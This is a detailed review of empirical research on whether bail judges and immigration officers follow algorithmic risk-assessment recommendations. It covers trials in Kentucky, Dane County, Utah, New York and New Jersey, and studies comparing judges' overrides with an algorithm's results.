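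New information about risk does not easily explain this result. However, Albright again used high-risk defendants as the comparison group, who have little in common with people with no record facing a misdemeanor charge. Other changes in how judges treated minor cases after June 2011 could have contributed.

An older study of sentencing also suggests that recommendations have effects of their own. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl studied arithmetic mistakes that made the sentences recommended under sentencing guidelines too high or too low for the facts of the case. Albright reports that the mistaken recommendations affected the sentences judges imposed. This is strong evidence that the recommended number matters, though a judge who did not notice the mistake may have taken the number as information about how serious the case was.

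### The effect of a label

The 9.9-point jump between scores of 5 and 6 is evidence that judges also respond to the prediction, which they hear simplified into a risk category. Defendants with a 5 and those with a 6 have nearly the same predicted risk, and after June 2011 they received much the same recommendation. Judges still granted non-financial release noticeably more often when the officer said "low" than when he said "moderate".

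In a 2018 working paper, Bo Cowgill, an economist at Columbia Business School, used the same kind of method to study risk labels in Florida. According to Albright, he found that abrupt changes in the label had a causal effect on criminal proceedings. People on either side of a label boundary have similar scores, so an effect like this comes mostly from how an agency groups the scores. A judge given only the number would have little reason to treat a 5 and a 6 so differently.

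At Kentucky's upper cut-off, the label's effect could be anywhere from zero to 8.1 points, compared with 4.6 to 6.2 for the recommendation. Albright's data therefore show that the recommendation had its own effect, but not that this effect was larger than the label's.

### Is blame the reason?

Albright interprets her results as evidence that recommendations change judges' incentives. She told McKay that after the law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature" instead of to the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the legislature told her to release people like him.

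Court records don't record blame, so Albright has to infer its role from judges' decisions. She shows that decisions moved in the direction that less blame would produce, but other causes would move them the same way. Her inequality depends on the harm a judge sees in detention relative to the blame she expects for a bad release. A judge who came to see needless detention as worse, perhaps because the legislature had just told her that the jails were too full, would release the same extra defendants as a judge who feared less blame, so data on bail decisions alone can't show which change occurred.

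Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it was law, and some presumably obey a statute whatever the voters think. This affects how far the result applies elsewhere, because a county agency that prints "release recommended" on a report does not have a legislature's authority. Having to give a reason for an override may also have led some judges to follow the recommendation, although a few words were enough.

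The recommendation may also have conveyed information about risk, even to judges who already knew the level. Because the levels are only relative, a judge might have reasoned that the legislature would not favor releasing moderate-risk defendants unless most of them behaved well. The rise among misdemeanor defendants with a score of 0 counts against this explanation, since judges needed little reassurance about them.

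Albright offers some anecdotes to support the role of blame. News reports from New York City describe judges who routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. The Milwaukee case suggests that a score can increase blame for officials who go against it. It also conflicts with Albright's model, which assumes that officials face no blame for misconduct after money bail because their strictness looks justified. Allowing for such blame would make the model more realistic, and a recommendation to release would still push the judge in the same direction.

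Stevenson found that non-financial release later declined, which is hard to explain with a simple version of the theory. The default remained formally in place, so whatever protection from blame it gave judges should have lasted. Judges may have learned from experience that voters and newspapers blamed them anyway, but Albright's data end in June 2013 and cannot be used to test this.

Albright's wording has become more cautious. She referred to "reputational cover" in the 2024 draft and to reduced liability in the April 2025 draft. In a later abstract, she says only that recommendations may change the downsides of certain decisions, and that algorithms can influence decisions through preferences as well as predictions. This broader claim fits the evidence better because it covers judges who come to dislike detention more as well as those who come to fear blame less. In December 2025, Albright's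 CV listed the paper as under revision for the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, so it had not yet completed peer review.

### Judges before an election

A better test of the blame explanation would compare judges who face different amounts of public scrutiny but receive the same kind of recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) comes close to this by studying bail judges in competitive partisan elections. It covers 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 were up for reelection in 2017, and the other 38 are the comparison group.

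The algorithm recommended detention for 20 percent of defendants. Angelova and colleagues report that these judges released 67 percent of those defendants anyway, compared with 88 percent of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing. Over the whole period, the two groups of judges had almost identical release rates for both sets of defendants.

Just before the election, the judges who were up for reelection became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. They had probably not come to trust the algorithm more, because that trust would presumably have lasted past the vote. Concern about how a release would look to voters explains the pattern better.

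It is less clear that the recommendation itself increased that concern. Judges may become harsher before elections anyway, especially toward people who would look dangerous even without a score. Hunter's *Elected Judges More Punitive Just Before Elections* describes earlier research in which trial judges gave more jail and prison time to people convicted of serious felonies as reelection approached. To separate this general harshness from deference to the tool, researchers would need similar high-risk defendants who came before the same judges without a recommendation, but everyone in the election data had one. Only 17 judges were up for reelection, so the result could also depend on a few of them.

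Pretrial misconduct changed little when the judges became stricter, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that such scrutiny did not make judges use the algorithm more effectively. But there was little room for improvement. If judges had detained an extra 10 in every 100 defendants recommended for detention (an invented figure), they would have detained an extra 2 in every 100 defendants overall, and misconduct could have fallen by at most 2 percentage points.

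Albright also cites a finding by the same three economists that judges make harsher decisions after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. That arrest is not evidence of the risk posed by the next person in court. It may make judges more afraid of blame, or it may make violence easier to imagine and so lead them to overestimate the risk.

### When the release recommendation disappeared

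US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made the opposite change to Kentucky's. A risk tool advises its officers on whether to detain or release people in immigration proceedings. Until 5 June 2017, the tool could recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine of ten cases.

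*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared cases just before and just after the change and found that the release rate, including releases on bond, fell at once from around 10 percent to around 5 percent. Officers overrode the tool's advice to detain only slightly more often than before, even though it now gave that advice for many people whom it would previously have recommended for release or referred to a supervisor. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the advice, so some of the fall came from supervisors' decisions.

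According to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, the Department of Homeland Security said it had removed the recommendation to bring the process into line with an executive order on border security. President Trump had signed that order early in his administration. Officers had already been working under it for some time, so it does not easily explain a sudden drop on 5 June. The software update, or instructions that came with it, seems a more likely cause.

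Unlike Albright's study, Hausman's cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. When ICE changed the tool's recommendations, it also changed how the tool scored flight risk, so officers may have detained more people because the tool now rated them as more likely to flee. The fall by half in releases is the effect of the whole update.

ICE officers also differ from judges in a way that matters for the blame explanation. They answer to supervisors who can reverse a release, so going against the tool has direct consequences for them that judges do not face. Even so, before June 2017 they overrode advice to release well over half the time, though they almost never overrode advice to detain. Kentucky's judges also overrode most recommendations of release, which suggests that both groups gave more weight to the risk of a bad release than the recommendations' designers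 did.

ICE officers used the tool less consistently in later years. An inspector general's review, described in HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, found that officers had skipped the assessment for about a third of some 244,000 detained people. In 71 percent of the sampled cases where ICE released someone against the tool's recommendation, officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified the release.

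## Do bail judges in other places follow the scores?

Outside Kentucky, bail judges follow the scores' recommendations between about 30 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the place and on what the tool recommends. In two places, researchers randomly chose which cases came with a score, so they could also measure how much the score influenced judges. Seeing the score raised agreement by about 6 percentage points in both Dane County, Wisconsin, and four Utah counties, but Dane County's judges ended up agreeing with the tool in 76 percent of cases and Utah's in only 48 percent.

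### A trial by case number

The Dane County trial tested the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, calls it the first randomized field trial of how such risk assessments affect judges' decisions. The PSA gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no warning of violent crime. A local formula, the decision-making framework, turns these into a recommendation. The main choice in Dane County is between cash bail and a "signature bond", the county's name for non-financial release. Wisconsin has no bail bondsmen, so a defendant with cash bail has to deposit the money himself or find someone who will.

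Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not see the pending case numbers, so they could not steer a case into either group. The printout listed the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defense lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job and family.

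Because the clerks scored every case, the researchers can compare how often decisions matched the tool's recommendation when the judge saw it and when the judge didn't.

The researchers analyzed only each person's first arrest in the study period, to limit any carry-over between the judge's cases with and without a printout. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations with the Dane County data to examine the related problem of how the estimated effect changes when researchers spread the cases differently among judges.

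### More agreement, but no less cash bail

The two main papers on the trial cover 1,891 first arrests from its first year. Imai and colleagues found that the report had little overall effect on bail. The judge granted signature bonds in 705 of 943 cases without the report and 705 of 948 with it, or about 75 percent in both groups.

It would be easy to conclude that the judge ignored the report. But Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, with a standard error of 2.0. Counts in a 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues show how both findings can be true:

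| PSA recommendation | Agreement without the report | Agreement with the report | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85% (510 of 599) | 89% (543 of 613) | 3.4 |
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) | 8.3 |
| All cases | 70% (659 of 943) | 76% (716 of 948) | 5.6 |

The report made the judge more lenient toward some defendants and stricter toward others, and the two changes cancelled out overall. Of every 76 decisions that matched the recommendation, about 70 would have matched it without the report.

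When the judge overrode the PSA, it was usually to be more lenient. In cases where the judge had the report, the judge granted a signature bond against the recommendation 162 times and set cash bail against it 70 times.

Imai and colleagues also saw signs that the report affected decisions differently for women and men. Signature bonds rose from 79 to 84 percent among women and fell from 74 to 72 percent among men. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, and with about 200 women in each group, the rise could easily be chance.

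### Did the report make decisions more accurate?

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime (or misses court, if that is the outcome of interest). A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. False positives are invisible because of the selective outcomes problem, but the trial makes it possible to measure how the report changed their number:

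1. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so the same share of each would stay out of trouble on a signature bond.
2. Each of these people received either a signature bond, which was correct and which researchers can observe, or cash bail, which was a mistake that they cannot.
3. If the share who correctly received a signature bond rises by 1 point, the share who needlessly received cash bail must fall by 1 point.

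The counts in Imai and colleagues' paper allow a rough version of this calculation for new criminal activity. Signature bonds with no new crime rose from 52.4 to 53.1 percent of all cases, so unnecessary cash bail fell by 0.7 points. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4 to 21.3 percent. Total mistakes therefore fell by about 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change, using slightly updated data and a more refined method. The trial rules out a large improvement but could have missed an improvement of a few points.

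The researchers then estimated how the PSA would have done alone. No defendant in the trial had his bail set by the PSA, so they could only calculate a range of possible answers. The PSA would clearly have produced more false positives, because it recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants and the judge imposed it on only 25 percent. The difference in false negatives was mostly not significant.

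Whether the judge or the PSA did better overall depends on how bad each mistake is. For new criminal activity, the evidence favors the judge if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data do not show which did better, and they do not favor the PSA at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. According to the paper's summary, replacing the judge with the algorithm gives worse results, but the data on new crime do not support that conclusion if the two mistakes are considered equally bad.

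Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama3, an open language model from Meta that newer models have since surpassed. They gave it the PSA's inputs for each defendant, but not the police account of the arrest, which the judge had in every case. They then asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Like the PSA's recommendations, Llama3's choices were harsher than the judge's and would have produced substantially more false positives, with no clear difference in false negatives. The judge never saw Llama3's answers, so the test doesn't show whether judges would follow a language model.

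Another problem is that this method treats cash bail as the right decision whenever a defendant would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if he would pay the bail and commit the same crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller measure would consider what happens under both decisions, which would require stronger assumptions.

### Results from the whole trial

The county received the final results in January 2024. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, cover all 30 months of cases and a two-year follow-up. They confirm that the PSA-DMF report moved the decisions of commissioners, the judicial officers who run these hearings, modestly toward its recommendations.

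The shift was fairly large for some defendants. Among those who scored 5 for new criminal activity, the second-highest score, 58 percent received signature bonds without the report and 45 percent with it. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference, rising from 19 to 30 percent. Prosecutors and defense lawyers received the report in the same cases as the commissioner, so some of its effect may have come through their arguments.

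Danser and colleagues found no significant difference in new criminal activity, which occurred in 28 percent of cases with the report and 27 percent without it. They also found no significant difference in missed court dates, violent crime or days in jail.

They offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the PSA did not sort people well by risk in Dane County, where rates of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from people who spent at least one day out of jail before their cases ended. Defendants with high scores received cash bail more often, so they may have had fewer days out of jail in which to miss court, which would make the scores look less predictive than they were.

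The second explanation is that bail rarely changes defendants' behavior. For example, Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would commit a new crime on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, moving 13 more of every 100 high-scoring defendants to cash bail would prevent misconduct by fewer than one of them. A trial of this size could not detect a difference that small, however closely the commissioners followed the score.

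In the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report.

### Utah's judges started from the other side

The same research group ran a similar trial in four Utah counties (Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber), with 9,855 first arrests. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe a process with even less discussion than Kentucky's phone calls. The judge logs into an online system, reads the charges and the officer's account of the arrest, searches the defendant's criminal history if she wishes, and decides without hearing from anyone. In the trial, judges also saw the PSA for randomly chosen defendants.

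The PSA recommended non-financial release for almost the same share of defendants as in Dane County. The judges' habits, however, were very different (the Utah figures are calculated from the paper's shares of all cases):

| | Dane County | Four Utah counties |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended non-financial release | 64% | 65% |
| Judges granted it without the PSA | 75% | 18% |
| Judges granted it with the PSA | 74% | 24% |
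| Agreement rate without the PSA | 70% | 42% |
| Agreement rate with the PSA | 76% | 48% |

Utah's judges were much stricter than the PSA. When it recommended release, they granted it in 20 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 28 percent after seeing it. With more than 3,000 such cases in each group, that 8-point rise is far too large to be chance. When the PSA recommended something stricter, the judges agreed about 85 percent of the time whether they saw the recommendation or not. Almost all of the PSA's influence in Utah was therefore to increase releases without money, whereas in Dane County it made some decisions more lenient and others stricter.

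Seeing the PSA reduced judges' disagreement with it by about 6 cases in every 100 in both Utah and Dane County. But Utah's judges disagreed with it more often when they did not see it, in 58 of every 100 cases, compared with 30 in Dane County. Seeing the PSA therefore removed about a tenth of the disagreements in Utah and about a fifth in Dane County. By that measure, Dane County's judges were roughly twice as responsive.

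The trials cannot show why the judges' starting points differed so much. In Utah, no defense lawyer was present when judges made their decisions, which may have made them more cautious, but state law, local custom and the mix of charges also differ between places.

### Agreement rates without a trial

Most jurisdictions have never withheld the score from a random group of judges, so they can report only how often decisions match recommendations. New York City has one of the largest such records. Staff interview people before their first court appearance and calculate a Release Assessment, which predicts whether they will return to court. The judge, prosecutor and defense all receive the result.

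*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) covers 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The assessment recommended release on recognizance for 88 percent of the defendants. Judges followed that recommendation in 83 percent of misdemeanor cases, 51 percent of nonviolent felony cases and 30 percent of violent felony cases. State law requires judges to consider what will bring the defendant back to court, and Goh and colleagues report that a violent charge is not associated with worse attendance.

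New York judges who overrode a recommendation did not necessarily jail the defendant, so counting only how often they followed recommendations makes them look more inclined to detain than they were. In violent felony cases with a recommendation of release on recognizance, judges followed it about 30 percent of the time and set bail or ordered detention 41 percent of the time. Nearly all of the remaining defendants, about 29 percent, must have received supervised release, which requires no money.

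Differences between boroughs also suggest that agreement partly reflects judges' own leniency. In nonviolent felony cases, Bronx judges followed the release recommendation 72 percent of the time, against 39 to 43 percent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. But Bronx judges were also the most likely to release people whom the assessment did not recommend for release, so they seem to have been more lenient in general rather than more trusting of the tool. Goh and colleagues caution that they could not tell whether judges considered the assessment at all.

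Even a judge who follows every recommendation may not be following the score closely. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* examines the tables that 29 Indiana counties use to turn a risk level and a charge into a recommendation. The tables give more weight to the charge than to the risk level. The study estimates that if judges followed the recommendations at typical rates, the risk assessment would explain only 20 to 36 percent of the variation in their decisions.

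The table below compares these rates with those of the elected bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study. The rates for Dane County and Utah cover only cases where the judge saw the recommendation.

| Place | Tool and year | Recommendation | Agreement rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, Wisconsin | PSA, 2017–18 | Signature bond | 89% | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
| Dane County, Wisconsin | PSA, 2017–18 | Cash bail | 52% | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
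| Four Utah counties | PSA, published 2026 | Release on recognizance | 28% | Imai and colleagues |
| Four Utah counties | PSA, published 2026 | Anything stricter | 84% | Imai and colleagues |
| New York City, violent felonies | Release Assessment, 2021–23 | Release on recognizance | 30% | Goh and colleagues |
| New York City, nonviolent felonies | Release Assessment, 2021–23 | Release on recognizance | 51% | Goh and colleagues |
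| New York City, misdemeanors | Release Assessment, 2021–23 | Release on recognizance | 83% | Goh and colleagues |
| Courts with elected bail judges | Pretrial algorithm, 2016–19 | Release | 88% | Angelova and colleagues |
| Courts with elected bail judges | Pretrial algorithm, 2016–19 | Detention | 33% | Angelova and colleagues |

When judges depart from the recommendations, they are mostly stricter in some places and mostly more lenient in others. Utah's judges departed mostly in the stricter direction, as Kentucky's did from their default. Dane County's judges departed mostly toward leniency, as did those in Angelova and colleagues' study, who made about 13 lenient overrides and 10 harsh ones in every 100 hearings. The balance depends partly on where an agency sets its cut-offs. New York's tool, for example, recommends release for 88 percent of people, so judges have few chances to be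 more lenient than its recommendations.

### Why New Jersey's fall in detention does not measure the score

Supporters of risk assessment often cite New Jersey, which held far fewer people in jail before trial after its reform of 2017. The state adopted the PSA in that reform, but it also changed several other things that affect who goes to jail:

- **Money bail almost disappeared.** Many people who would once have stayed in jail for lack of money went home whatever their scores.
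- **Detention hearings took its place.** New Jersey amended its constitution to let judges hold some defendants without any bail. The prosecutor has to ask for this, so a defendant's release now depends partly on whether the prosecutor does so.
- **Police began to use the score as well.** According to MDRC, a research organization that evaluates social programs, an officer consults the PSA when deciding whether to seek a warrant, which means booking the person into jail, or to issue a summons and let him go. If officers issue more summonses, fewer people enter jail, and no judge has followed or overridden anything.

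Each of these changes could have reduced detention, and the statewide total doesn't show how much each one contributed. Even New Jersey Courts, the state's judiciary, credits the reduced use of money bail and the risk assessment together. It reports that the court appearance rate rose from 92.7 percent in 2014 to 97.1 percent in 2020, but that comparison doesn't separate the effects of the changes either, and the pandemic also disrupted the courts in 2020.

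Outcomes can change even when the general system stays the same. A later New Jersey Courts report put the rate of new criminal activity involving indictable offenses, the more serious crimes, at just under 14 percent in the reform's first three years, just above 20 percent from 2020 to 2022, and 17.6 percent in 2023.

Studies of New Jersey's courtrooms look more closely at what judges do with the score, though on a much smaller scale. Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025) observed virtual detention hearings in a single courtroom, with a sample of 330, and found that departures from the PSA were common. These hearings happen only when a prosecutor seeks detention, so they overrepresent cases where release is already contested. *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots* examines hearings on supervised release in two of the state's courts and tracks how often prosecutors asked to change the recommended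 level of monitoring and whether the court agreed. An override may therefore begin with the prosecutor rather than the judge.

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, presents a similar problem. It replaced an older risk tool with the PSA in 2014 and also changed related policies. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* estimates the combined effect of these changes.

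The trials in Wisconsin and Utah come closer to isolating the score's effect, because the rules on bail were the same for both groups of defendants. Showing judges the PSA did not change the use of cash bail in Dane County and raised non-financial release by about 5 percentage points in Utah. New Jersey's judges worked under different laws and might have responded more strongly to the score, but these results make it unlikely that the score alone caused most of the state's fall in detention.

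## When bail judges depart from the recommendation, are they right?

In the city with the most detailed evidence, judges who overrode the tool usually did worse than it would have. If the tool had released the same number of people, there would have been less pretrial misconduct among them. About one judge in ten did better than the tool. These results depend on estimates of how detained defendants would have behaved if released, and they assume that judges want only to prevent misconduct.

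### A simulation in which the algorithm decides

People came to see overrides as harmful largely because of *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 paper by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors. They trained an algorithm on New York City arrests and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 percent with the same share of defendants in jail, or the share in jail fell by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime.

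"Crime" here mostly means missing court. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US Justice Department summary of the working paper, the 24.7 percent is the fall in failures to appear, and other types of crime would have fallen by 11.1 percent.

The simulation releases some people whom judges jailed, so it has the selective outcomes problem. Kleinberg and his co-authors assumed these people would have had the same outcomes as released defendants with similar records. That assumption would make the algorithm look better than it is if, among defendants with similar records, judges had jailed the more dangerous ones.

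The researchers therefore added a test that needs fewer guesses. Cases reach New York's judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 (invented figures). The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and count the 10 the algorithm rates riskiest as jailed. They know the outcomes for all 90 because all were released, so they can compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. The algorithm did better in this test too.

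The simulation also assumes that judges were trying to prevent what the algorithm predicts. A judge who worried mainly about violence might have had good reason to rank defendants differently. But Kleinberg and his co-authors found that violent crime would also have fallen under the algorithm's ranking, so concern about violence does not explain the gap.

However, the simulation replaces the judge. A judge who sees a score can follow it in routine cases and depart from it only when she has information the tool lacks, so her overrides could be her best decisions.

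### Same number released, different people

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges' overrides of an algorithm's bail recommendations. Their data cover 37,855 bail hearings before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of committing a new crime. It recommends detention only for defendants who score 6 for new crime, about 16 percent of the total.

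Among defendants the tool recommended detaining, 54 percent got out, while 12 percent of those it recommended releasing stayed in jail. Judges did respond to the tool, as shown by a drop of nearly 14 percentage points in release rates at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detention.

These override rates are based on whether defendants were released, not on what the judge ordered. Angelova and colleagues count a defendant who pays bail as released and one who can't pay as detained. About four-fifths of the defendants released against a detention recommendation got out by paying bail, and the judge may not have expected some of them to pay.

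A judge with many overrides is not necessarily making mistakes, because she may simply want to release fewer people than the tool's designers did. Angelova and colleagues therefore hold the release rate fixed:

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Both rates cover released defendants only, and a positive result means that the judge did worse.

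In an invented example, two judges each see 100 defendants, 20 of whom would commit misconduct if released. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores, 12 of whom would commit misconduct. Each judge also releases 80, but holds 10 whom the algorithm would release and releases 10 whom it would hold.

| Invented figures | Algorithm | Judge A | Judge B | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
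| People released | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Misconduct avoided by holding 10 low scorers | – | 5 | 1 | – |
| Misconduct added by releasing 10 high scorers | – | 2 | 6 | – |
| Total misconduct | 12 | 9 | 17 | 16 |
| Misconduct rate | 15% | 11% | 21% | 20% |

Judges A and B have the same release rate and number of overrides. Judge A does about 4 percentage points better than the algorithm, while Judge B does about 6 points worse, and slightly worse than picking 80 people at random.

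A judge who released only the 70 lowest scorers would override 10 recommendations, but she would score the same as the algorithm on this measure because she followed its ranking and changed only the cutoff.

### Estimating what the algorithm would have done

Court records show each judge's misconduct rate, but the selective outcomes problem hides the algorithm's. Angelova and colleagues get around this with the court's duty schedule. The court runs day and night, and about 60 judges rotate through its shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place it is close to chance which judge hears a case. The estimate then takes four steps:

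1. Take all defendants at or below a given score, such as everyone whom the tool recommends for release. Each judge sees a similar mix of them.
2. For each judge, calculate the share she released and the misconduct rate among those people.
3. Plot the judges on a graph and extend the line of best fit to a release rate of 100 percent. A judge who released everyone would leave no outcomes missing, so the line's height at that point estimates the misconduct rate of the whole group.
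4. Repeat this for other scores. The results give the algorithm's misconduct rate at release rates from just under 70 percent to 100 percent, and each judge can be compared with it at her own release rate.

The third step gives a misconduct rate of 13.8 percent for defendants recommended for release and 14.7 percent for all defendants. Many judges already released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line often extends only slightly beyond the data.

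### Nine judges in ten did worse

Defendants released by judges had a misconduct rate on average 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm would have produced at the same release rate, or about 15 percent more misconduct. After adjusting for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better, while 69 percent did worse than a lottery would have. The split between 90 and 10 percent has stayed the same through several versions of the paper, including a 2022 draft and the article published online in 2025 in the *Review of Economic Studies*, which reports it in the abstract.

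Luck does not seem to explain the differences between judges, because those who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too.

Angelova and colleagues also conclude that the city could lower its misconduct rate by releasing everyone, since the rate was 15.9 percent among released defendants and an estimated 14.7 percent among all defendants. But the number of defendants who commit misconduct would rise from about 13 to nearly 15 of every 100, because only 83 of every 100 were free before.

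Results may differ elsewhere. In Dane County, researchers found no clear sign that the PSA alone would have done better than the judge, but they tested it at its own, stricter cut-off rather than at the judge's release rate.

### What the better judges did differently

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm (low-skill) from everyone else ("high-skill"). The high-skill group therefore includes some judges who were only less certain to be worse. High-skill judges heard about a fifth of the cases. Their decisions led to a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while low-skill judges' decisions led to a rate 3.5 points above it.

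High-skill judges overrode the tool about as often as low-skill judges, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. The high-skill judges were no more experienced, and their politics were similar. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill, but that difference could be due to chance after accounting for the judges' other characteristics.

The main difference seems to be how judges used private information, meaning facts they had that the tool did not use. Judges in this city usually decide before the hearing, based on a written report, so the researchers could see most of what the judges saw. Besides the scores, the report includes information such as the defendant's address and phone number, the details of the charges and any warnings from a pretrial officer.

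Angelova and colleagues built a model that imitated each group's usual decisions using only the facts available to the tool. High-skill judges' decisions led to less misconduct than their model's, so when private information made them depart from their usual decisions, it probably helped. Low-skill judges' decisions led to more misconduct than their model's. They were, for example, 9 percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, compared with 3 points for high-skill judges, though such an address is a weak predictor of risk. They also gave too little weight to some warnings that did predict misconduct.

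Low-skill judges also set money bail more often, by 10 percentage points among defendants with the same score, and did particularly badly in those cases. The report doesn't cover what a defendant can afford, so a judge who sets money bail has to guess who can pay. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim. If those conditions prevent misconduct, high-skill judges may have had better results without being better at predicting who was dangerous.

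Angelova and colleagues also measured the effect Albright mentions, in which judges become harsher after an unrelated defendant is arrested for a violent crime. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, her release rate for other defendants was 5.4 percentage points lower on average over the next four shifts, returning to normal by the fourth. Most of the extra detentions went against a recommendation to release.

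The drop was 5.6 points among low-skill judges and there was none among high-skill judges, though the difference between the two groups narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Misconduct hardly changed, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an improvement of several points. The judges' quick return to normal is better evidence that they overreacted, because if they had learned something real about risk, the change should have lasted longer than a few shifts.

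Letting only the best judges override the tool would require identifying them, and Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise for that.

### Judges who follow more release recommendations

A 2024 study from the research institute RAND compared judges who often follow recommendations to release with judges who seldom do (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*). It used descriptive statistics and regressions on data from release hearings, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024*.

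Fifteen percent of the judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. Judges with high rates of following these recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges with low rates, yet recidivism was no different among the defendants assigned to them. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the stricter judges followed the tool more often, they could release more people without affecting public safety.

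When judges departed from the tool, it was often because they penalized criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the tool did. Goh and colleagues found that New York City judges similarly gave extra weight to criminal history and living situation, even though the assessment already counts both. A judge's age, previous occupation and district also helped predict how often the judge followed the tool, but half of the variation between judges remained unexplained.

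If strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants, RAND's result suggests that many of the strict judges' overrides kept people in jail without reducing crime. It does not show that the tool ranks defendants better than judges do, because a judge who follows more release recommendations also releases more people, and she might have had the same results by being more lenient without a tool. RAND's study is therefore mainly evidence about how many people judges could safely release. Angelova and colleagues' study holds the release rate fixed, so it provides evidence about whether judges choose the right people to release.

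### Judges may have other aims

A judge who releases a risky defendant because he cares for three children will look like a poor forecaster, even if she predicted the risk correctly. The law leaves little room for such motives in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, because judges there may consider a defendant's circumstances only as far as they bear on the risk of misconduct. The same test would be much harder to interpret for sentencing judges, who may legitimately pursue several aims.

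*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts. In pretrial hearings, these judges cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, partly to cope with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. The election study also suggests that some judges think about voters.

Angelova and colleagues tested several other aims by changing what counts as misconduct. They also changed the way they drew the line through the judges' results:

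| Test | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, any misconduct | 90% | 69% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New arrests for violent crime only | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its social cost | 91% | 80% |
| Any misconduct, with a curved line | 98% | 92% |
| Any misconduct, ignoring differences between shifts | 97% | 41% |

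Low-skill judges did no better when only violent arrests counted, which suggests that they were not tolerating missed court dates in order to prevent violence. At least 74 percent of judges also did worse than the algorithm within every group of defendants the researchers checked, by race, age, education and seriousness of charge.

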